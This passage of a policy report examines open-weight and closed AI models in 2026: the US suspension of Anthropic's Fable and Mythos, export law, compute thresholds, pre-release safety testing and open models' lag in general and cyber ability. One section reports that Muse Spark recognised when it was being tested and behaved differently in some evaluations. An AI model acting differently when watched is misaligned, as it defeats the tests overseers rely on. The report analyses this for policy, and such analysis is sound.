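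The same fact rules out staged access once weights are published. Anthropic sells one model as two products, Fable and Mythos, which differ largely in the safeguards, including classifiers, that it runs on its own servers. If Fable's weights were published, anyone could run them without those safeguards and have something much closer to Mythos. A closed-model developer can widen access gradually and stop at any point. In late June, for example, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. An open-weight developer can stage access only before publication, for example by giving security teams a few months' head start to find and repair flaws.

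If a model is closed, its developer can use logs to find out who used a bypass and what for, and can warn the victims. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, investigators have to start with the victim's computers. But a published model is easier to study, because anyone can download it. In June, most outside researchers couldn't test the rival claims about Fable because the model was switched off, and the main accounts came from parties with a stake in the outcome.

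A developer can also withdraw a closed model, which took Anthropic a few hours. Unlike publication, withdrawal is reversible, and this affects how sure a government needs to be before it acts. Hoefer separates two grounds for control. A government can restrict a model for its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict every model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence was about marginal risk. In Hoefer's account, the case for the stricter approach is that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. While the weights stay closed, errors in both directions do less harm. A government that waits can still have the model withdrawn later, though it can't undo attacks that have already happened, and a government that acts too soon can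 allow the model back.

Withdrawing a closed model does little to hinder attackers if they can download another that does the same work. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it held the weights, but according to Anthropic's evidence, a downloadable model could do the specific tasks in the Amazon report. Mythos could do other things that no downloadable model could, so the power to withdraw it stayed valuable as long as no open-weight model matched it.

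The order also assumed more precise control than Anthropic had. Commerce wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic could only exclude everyone. A rule that relies on developers to admit some users and refuse others works only if they already have identity checks in place.

### Partial substitutes

Three measures can recover some of this control over a published model. The licence is the weakest, because it usually restrains a business with a reputation and assets to lose but not an anonymous attacker.

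Removing a model from hosting sites does more against casual misuse, but the sites currently have little legal reason to remove one. According to War on the Rocks, nobody in the United States bears responsibility for harms from hosting or publishing open-weight models. It suggests that Congress extend software liability to the distribution of these models, but leaves open whether a site such as Hugging Face should have to run basic checks on the models it offers.

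Governments can do more about the companies that run published models for customers. Many businesses use the largest of these models through a hosting service instead of running their own copy. A law requiring such services to keep logs, suspend abusive users or drop a particular model would restore much of what a closed-model developer can do, at least for ordinary customers of companies subject to that law. It would not stop a well-funded group from renting chips and running its own copy.

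The American government has also considered acting against the developers. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. That could make a listed company's next model harder to build, but it would not affect copies of models the company has already published.

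### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government had none of Anthropic's technical powers. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable, so officials needed a law to compel it, and it is doubtful that they had one.

The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, without public consultation, that a certain export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person in the world.

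A licence requirement needs an export, and it isn't obvious what crosses a border when someone in Canada types a question and Anthropic's servers send back an answer. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The weights are plainly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees.
- Some answers might count, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. This would justify blocking particular answers more easily than blocking all foreign users.
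- Access to the running model might itself be the export. The order depended on this reading, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would probably be unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access.

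The government's best argument is probably distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can send Fable enough questions to build a model with similar abilities, access may in effect hand over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes laboriously work backwards from object code to source code. Yet the rule that treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export expressly excludes object code. If the risk of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The analogy is persuasive as long as distillation is also laborious, and weakens as distillation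 gets easier.

A customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing partly that the order exceeded the government's authority. The controls were lifted a week later, but Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them, so the question of authority remained open. The emergency powers in the bills before Congress would give the government a firmer basis for ordering a closed model offline. Published weights would probably be exempt from export controls, as they were under the 2025 rule.

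### What this control costs

Many security specialists thought the order made the United States less safe. Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly 150 of them signed an open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, complaining that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw, so a filter that stops one group will also hinder the other. Moussouris said that no fix for the Amazon technique would leave the model as useful to defenders, and the new classifier's extra false alarms suggest she was at least partly right.

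The vetted users of Mythos had more reason to complain, because the reported bypass concerned Fable, but they lost their model for two weeks too. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Glasswing's foreign partners. But most of this disruption came from the breadth of the order. A narrower one could have let the organisations Anthropic had already vetted keep using Mythos.

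Other customers had no warning. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, told the court that it had lost the tool at the centre of its work "instantaneously" and called the harm "existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Existential harm is hard to believe when the model had been on sale for three days and Opus 4.8 was still running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated process that might call the two models, directly or through another supplier. The precedent is more worrying than the damage, because losing a model that such systems had relied on for two years would be much worse.

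Foreign governments drew a broader conclusion. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described the suspension as the moment when the threat of an American "kill switch" became real, and called for greater and more open European autonomy. Foreign hospitals and ministries that run on a hosted American model depend on the American government as well as the developer. Downloaded weights remove that particular risk because the American government can't switch off a copy in a French data centre, but nobody can recall a dangerous copy either.

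Open weights don't make a country independent, because it still needs chips to run them on and somebody to publish the next model. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told The Decoder that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights, so Europe needs several developers of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Mythos, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic would have been little help by itself in June, when the order came from the US government, so this approach would depend mainly on the trade threats. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that the free Chinese models also create dependence, because their developers give away the weights and sell the technology around them.

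Some customers moved to downloadable models, but it is difficult to say how many did so because of the suspension. American companies' use of Chinese AI services surged in June, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, but price was also a motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Fable and about $0.87 from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by using more Chinese models. The broader shift to open models was gradual. Among businesses that buy AI through Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune.

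Those platforms can cut off a customer as abruptly as Anthropic did. But the customer can then look for another company that runs the same weights, which no customer of Fable could do in June.

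## What did the releases from Llama 3.1 405B to the models of 2026 show?

Between July 2024 and December 2026, American and Chinese companies published the weights of models that were close to the best available at the time. Each company gave up custody of its model and most of its power to intervene. The releases differed in how they affected exclusivity and accountability, and in whether the model would have counted as dangerous under any law.

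### From Llama to gpt-oss

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024 and presented it as the first downloadable model to rival the best closed ones. The licence was free for almost everyone, but it forbade a list of harmful uses and required companies to get Meta's permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users. From that day, developers no longer had exclusive access to whatever the model could do, because anyone who could afford a rack of chips could run it. Meta was still accountable for the model, since it is a large American company with European offices and regulators could question it at any time.

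DeepSeek's releases also made accountability doubtful, because American regulators had little power over the company, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund. It published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most standard tests, and that R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. R1 carried the MIT licence, which lets people do nearly anything with the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice.

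Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it had made by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers. Two of the six were based on Meta's Llama. A Chinese company had thus altered an American model and released the result publicly, so the chains of modification across borders that Casper and colleagues warned about were already ordinary practice.

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, mattered more for its range than for its best model. Its eight models came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT. The largest had 235 billion weights and the smallest 0.6 billion, few enough to run on a phone. Small models weaken exclusivity by bringing abilities that once needed a data centre to machines that people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay before such abilities reach consumer graphics chips at a year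 or less.

In the same month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight models in more than five years, according to GeekWire. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* reported that the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Two days after releasing them, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. The same company may publish one model and sell access to another in the same week, so a regulator can't classify companies as open or closed and watch only the open ones.

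### The models of 2026

The strongest open-weight models of mid-2026 came from two Chinese companies. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 on 18 August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says open-weight models became useful as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was also plainly dangerous in one respect, because testers at Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Regulators can no longer assume that only a few known companies hold a model with that ability.

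US sanctions did not stop Z.AI from publishing open-weight models. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases includes four GLM models from after that date. The listing may still have slowed the company or raised its costs.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and need eighteen 80-gigabyte chips to hold them. Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, which ranks ahead of every other open-weight model on most of the public tests in Amazon's comparison (2026).

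American companies had fallen well behind by then. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one until Meta published Muse Spark Open in mid-October. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Amazon calls it the strongest American open-weight model (Cornelißen 2026, *Amazon Ergo*), but an Amazon executive conceded at the launch that the newest closed models were still better. On Epoch AI's measures, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability and by six or seven in cybersecurity.

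| Model | Developer and country | Release | Weights (active per token) | Licence | Training operations, where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | July 2024 | 405 billion (all) | Meta's own, with a use policy | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | DeepSeek's own; MIT from March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | Slightly more than V3 |
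| Qwen3, largest | Alibaba, China | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117 billion (5 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Roughly 3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI, China | June 2026 | – | MIT | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, with a revenue threshold | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | August 2026 | – | Z.AI's own, with a security review for the largest companies | – |
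| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) | Meta's own, with a use policy and a revenue threshold | – |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | Amazon's own, with a use policy and a revenue threshold | – |

Licences have become stricter since R1, mostly to protect income. Under Ergo's terms, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million in any twelve-month period, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot and Meta have similar clauses. Lambert expects that many companies will ignore Meta's terms and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. He says almost nobody has complied with the rule about displaying the model's brand.

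Still, these clauses could accidentally help with safety. The models are now so large that most customers will rent them. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that the smallest official copy of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and the recommended server costs $400,000 to $500,000. If the big hosts have to sign a contract with the developer, the developer knows who they are and could require them to keep logs or install a new filter. The developer would regain a little of its power to intervene, but only over hosts that want to stay on good terms with it.

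### What a compute threshold catches

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations or the American states' 10²⁶. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

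The formula counts active weights because most recent models are mixtures of experts. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, describes the design: the developer divides the model into smaller networks, and the model uses only some of them at a time. Llama 3.1 405B has the older design and uses all of its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and DeepSeek on 14.8 trillion, which gives:

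- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's was a third of the threshold. Yet V3, released only five months later, was at least as good on most of DeepSeek's tests. Most of the difference in compute comes from V3's design, which uses only some of its weights for each token. If it had used all of them, training on the same data would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

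R1 makes the problem worse. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3's training run. Neither figure includes earlier experiments or staff. The extra training added little to the total compute, but it took a model that already gave good answers to a level in mathematics and programming that only OpenAI had clearly reached before.

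The other models of 2025 also stayed below the line. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the training compute for its largest model comes to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. Z.AI's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active weights and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

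Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because models trained with more compute are not always more capable. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. This took around 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as V3, which was clearly the better model. A threshold low enough to include V3 would also include many weaker models, and after six months of better engineering, developers would be able to train a similar model without reaching it.

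For the newest models, the same formula can give the number of training tokens needed to cross each threshold. A model of Ergo's size crosses the European threshold after 30 trillion tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3, and the American one after 300 trillion. So Ergo could easily fall under the EU's presumption, but it probably isn't a frontier model under Californian law unless Amazon did an enormous amount of further training after the first stage. The simple formula leaves out such training, which is growing, and the compute used for any other model whose answers a developer trained on. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

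A regulator can't do these calculations alone, because only the developer knows the number of training tokens, although the number of weights is visible in the downloaded files. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

In December 2026 it became clear that the American compute threshold also fails to identify the leading closed models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

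California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its reports on new models. A developer that has crossed it once stays subject to the law, but doesn't have to report on a later, better model trained with less computing power than that. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The next company to reach that level of capability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may never have crossed the threshold, and would then have no obligations under the law.

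Meta said in April that its Muse Spark work let it match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). That is a company's claim about its own progress, but like the Claude figures, it fits the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is of limited help here, because designation takes time and a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. For designation to work on an open-weight model, officials would have to learn what the model can do before the developer releases it, and nobody has to tell them about a model below the threshold.

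### What developers tested before publishing

No law required these companies to test before the first releases, so each company decided what to publish about dangerous abilities, and their disclosures varied widely.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the paper Meta released with the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, describes two experiments on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do without it. In the first, 62 volunteers from Meta's staff tried hacking challenges with and without the model. In the second, pairs of people spent six hours planning a biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well, and experts graded the plans. Meta found no significant uplift in either experiment. Because the groups were small, the results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

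DeepSeek's and Alibaba's technical reports on V3, R1 and Qwen3 included many scores in mathematics and programming but no tests of help with weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to its R1 paper when *Nature* published it in September 2025, after people had been downloading the model for eight months.

In the most relevant test, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before release to make it as harmful as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. An attacker with the weights can do the same fine-tuning, so testing an open-weight model only as released can miss the danger.

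By 2026, developers had published much more about their safety policies than they had in early 2025. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework during 2025, mostly without a legal duty to do so. Z.AI worked with Concordia AI to write one specifically for open weights (Tse and colleagues). But a framework describes how a company intends to make decisions, and outsiders need the results of applying it to a particular model.

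Muse Spark shows how results for a closed model can mislead when the developer later opens it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the closed version launched in April 2026 and concludes that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" bring catastrophic risks down to an acceptable level. Some of those safeguards run on Meta's servers, so a downloaded copy lacks them. Meta evidently recognized this, since it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training to make it harder to misuse on its own and advised anyone deploying it to add further protection. Lambert thinks the published model is probably a retrained Muse Spark 1.2, and that the safety training lowered its score on a standard index of ability by about one point. That small loss is encouraging, but whether the safety training was enough depends on what the model can do after someone tries to undo that training,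 which the April report doesn't show.

The April tests had a second problem. The research organisation Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found in a follow-up that this changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that such awareness has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. The test before publication is the last one that can change the outcome for an open-weight developer, so it ought to be stricter than a closed-model developer's, but no general rule currently requires this.

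### Why companies publish, and why some stop

Companies usually publish model weights because they make their money elsewhere. When Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that he didn't want the company to depend on a rival's closed system. Economists call this commoditising the complement. If models are free, the things a company sells alongside them become more valuable. Amazon sells computing power, and The Rundown AI notes that Ergo could bring it customers who want the model hosted on Amazon's own chips. This also explains why the licence charges only rival hosts.

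Publishing a model's weights also wins users, especially abroad. Foreign customers who wouldn't trust a company with their data may still download its model. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter's customers switch between models more than most users do, so the Chinese share of all use is surely smaller, but it was large enough to worry American companies. Matt Wood of Amazon's cloud business told GeekWire, in remarks that Gupta quotes, that the US had no competitive open-weight model and should have one.

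Competition from open models can lead other developers to release weights too. Days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and it released gpt-oss that August. Developers also have other motives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing earns respect and helps attract talented people. Lambert, who builds open models himself, adds scientific progress and the fear of leaving such a powerful technology to a handful of companies.

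The US and Chinese governments have encouraged open-weight releases. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for support for open-weight models because of their value in commerce, research and foreign policy. A month later, China's State Council told officials to promote open-source AI. Each government wants the world to build on its own companies' models, so each will hesitate to make publishing weights difficult.

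Meta is the clearest case of a company that changed its mind about open weights, and it did so twice. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Before that, Llama 4 had disappointed users, and critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, as *Life After Llama* recounts. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and hired researchers at very high salaries. Giving the result to competitors looks less attractive after an investment like that. Zuckerberg had also written in July 2025 that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Even so, on the day Muse Spark came out, he promised new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's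 Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported, and Meta published one six months later.

Meta did not publish the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder, which it had launched a few days before the much weaker Muse Spark Open. Alibaba had done something similar in 2025. It published all of Qwen3 in April, but in September it released the larger Qwen3-Max, with more than a trillion weights, only through its own services. It kept publishing other models, including Qwen3.5 in February 2026. In July it previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, which Tunguz counted among the open releases he expected that summer.

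OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have kept their strongest model closed while publishing a weaker one, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and now Amazon have published their best. The most likely explanation is that publishing its best model suits a company that is behind, because it has few paying customers to lose and a free model gets it noticed. Once a company has a model people will pay the top price for, it has a reason to keep that model closed.

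If that is right, commercial incentives will tend to keep the very best models closed without any law. This supports the premise for rules aimed at whichever model is leading, but not for rules aimed at a fixed capability, because companies that are behind match the leaders' earlier capabilities within months, and they are the ones with reasons to release the weights. The incentive is also unreliable for the leading companies. Meta's policy reversed twice in little more than a year, largely on one man's judgement, and a regulator would have had little chance of predicting either change.

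### Outside the law, or inside it and exempt

Developers' exclusive control of the weights ended in much the same way for all these models, but the publishers' legal positions were very different.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are in practice outside American jurisdiction, so California can't enforce its requirement to publish a safety framework against them. China does regulate AI services offered to its public and has proposed controls on exporting some models. European law goes further than American law on paper, because the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact, but the Act waives that duty for free and open-source models without systemic risk. A Chinese developer whose model is released under an MIT licence and was trained with fewer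 than 10²⁵ operations may therefore have no EU representative for the Commission to contact.

American law can easily reach Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, but its definitions leave out their open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of its time, came out while Californian legislators were debating SB 1047. The bill would not have covered it, because the model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the bill's threshold was also 10²⁶. The model exceeds the threshold in European law, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before August 2025. Ergo and Muse Spark Open came out after the White House drew up its vetting framework, which excludes open-weight models.

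These two failures call for different remedies. Congress could end the American exemptions with an ordinary amendment, for instance by requiring any developer whose model passes a capability test to run further tests before publication, however little computing power the model took. Such an amendment would have covered Ergo but would not have delayed Kimi K3, and if it made American companies publish less, some of their users would download Chinese models instead. This is the strongest argument for leaving the exemption alone, but it is weaker than it seems, because testing is a small part of the cost of building a trillion-weight model, and Amazon published Ergo when stronger Chinese models were already free because its customers wanted an American one.

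## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

Companies that trail the leaders have commercial reasons to publish their weights, so the premise holds for any given capability for about as long as they take to catch up. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from about two months to about ten. Much of that variation comes from the choice of test, and some from which dates mark the start and end of the lag.

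### Measuring the lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score on the day its weights became public and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For example, DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and a closed model had first reached R1's score 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

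By the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Ergo's figure isn't comparable with K3.1 Pro's, because K3.1 Pro had passed Ergo's score four weeks before Ergo came out. Ergo's 175-day lag shows how far American open-weight models trail, but closed developers lose exclusivity as soon as an open-weight model from any country catches up.

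The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model is released. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. An analyst who averages over every day of the year will therefore report a longer lag than one who looks only at release days, even if both use the same scores.

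The gap in time also differs from the gap in ability. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody can yet convert those 31 points into months, because no open-weight model has reached 368. The current lag could turn out longer or shorter than the completed ones.

### Estimates for general ability

Epoch AI has published two estimates based on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025, it measured how much later open-weight models reached the same scores as closed models, using scores that both had reached since January 2023. The average lag was about three and a half months, which Epoch rounds to three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

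Because the scores are noisy, an open-weight model counted as having caught up if the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no measurable lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag rose to six months if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. Changing this rule moves the estimate by more than the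 difference between the October and May estimates, so those two estimates are poor evidence that the lag has grown.

The choice of index can matter even more. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the release-day method to a different Artificial Analysis index and found DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch's October 2025 index, V3 scored higher than any closed model released before o1-mini, which puts it about three and a half months behind. The index that gave the 9.8-month lag uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, so older models score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. Its lags for recent models, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2, are probably more reliable.

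These indexes rely heavily on public tests, which developers can prepare for. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared nine public ones with eight whose questions the testers try to keep private. It measured the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

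The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat longer than the real one. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Some closed-model developers have also had access to parts of the private tests.

Evidence from less familiar tasks suggests that public scores make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI found that they lagged the closed frontier by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

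It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras, each of which began when a leading company produced a new kind of model. Rivals then worked out how it had done so and caught up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

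This conclusion depends on which models Cloutier and colleagues compare. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests. They also found that R1 fell 12 points short of the first reasoning model and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with a revised R1 in May 2025, whereas on Raschka's index the original R1 had already closed it. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend, with the lag shortest around R1's release and growing afterwards. The cycle they describe seems better supported than the halving. If they are right, the lag will look long just after a leading company's breakthrough and short once others have copied it.

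### Cyberattacks

A rule about cyber weapons depends on how far open-weight models lag in cyber ability, which can differ from their lag in general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed measurements in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw or taking apart an unfamiliar program. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested whether models could attack simulated networks from start to finish. One network has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven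 months older.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. They are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, though they lack the defenders a real network would have. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

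The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks but finds a longer lag in overall ability. The table shows how much the estimated lag for this one model depends on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2, published in June 2026 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
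| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, by Z.ai's own account | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

CAISI disputes Z.ai's account of GLM-5.2's coding ability. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. It scored 42%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap is probably larger on the unpublished test partly because Z.ai could not have prepared for it.

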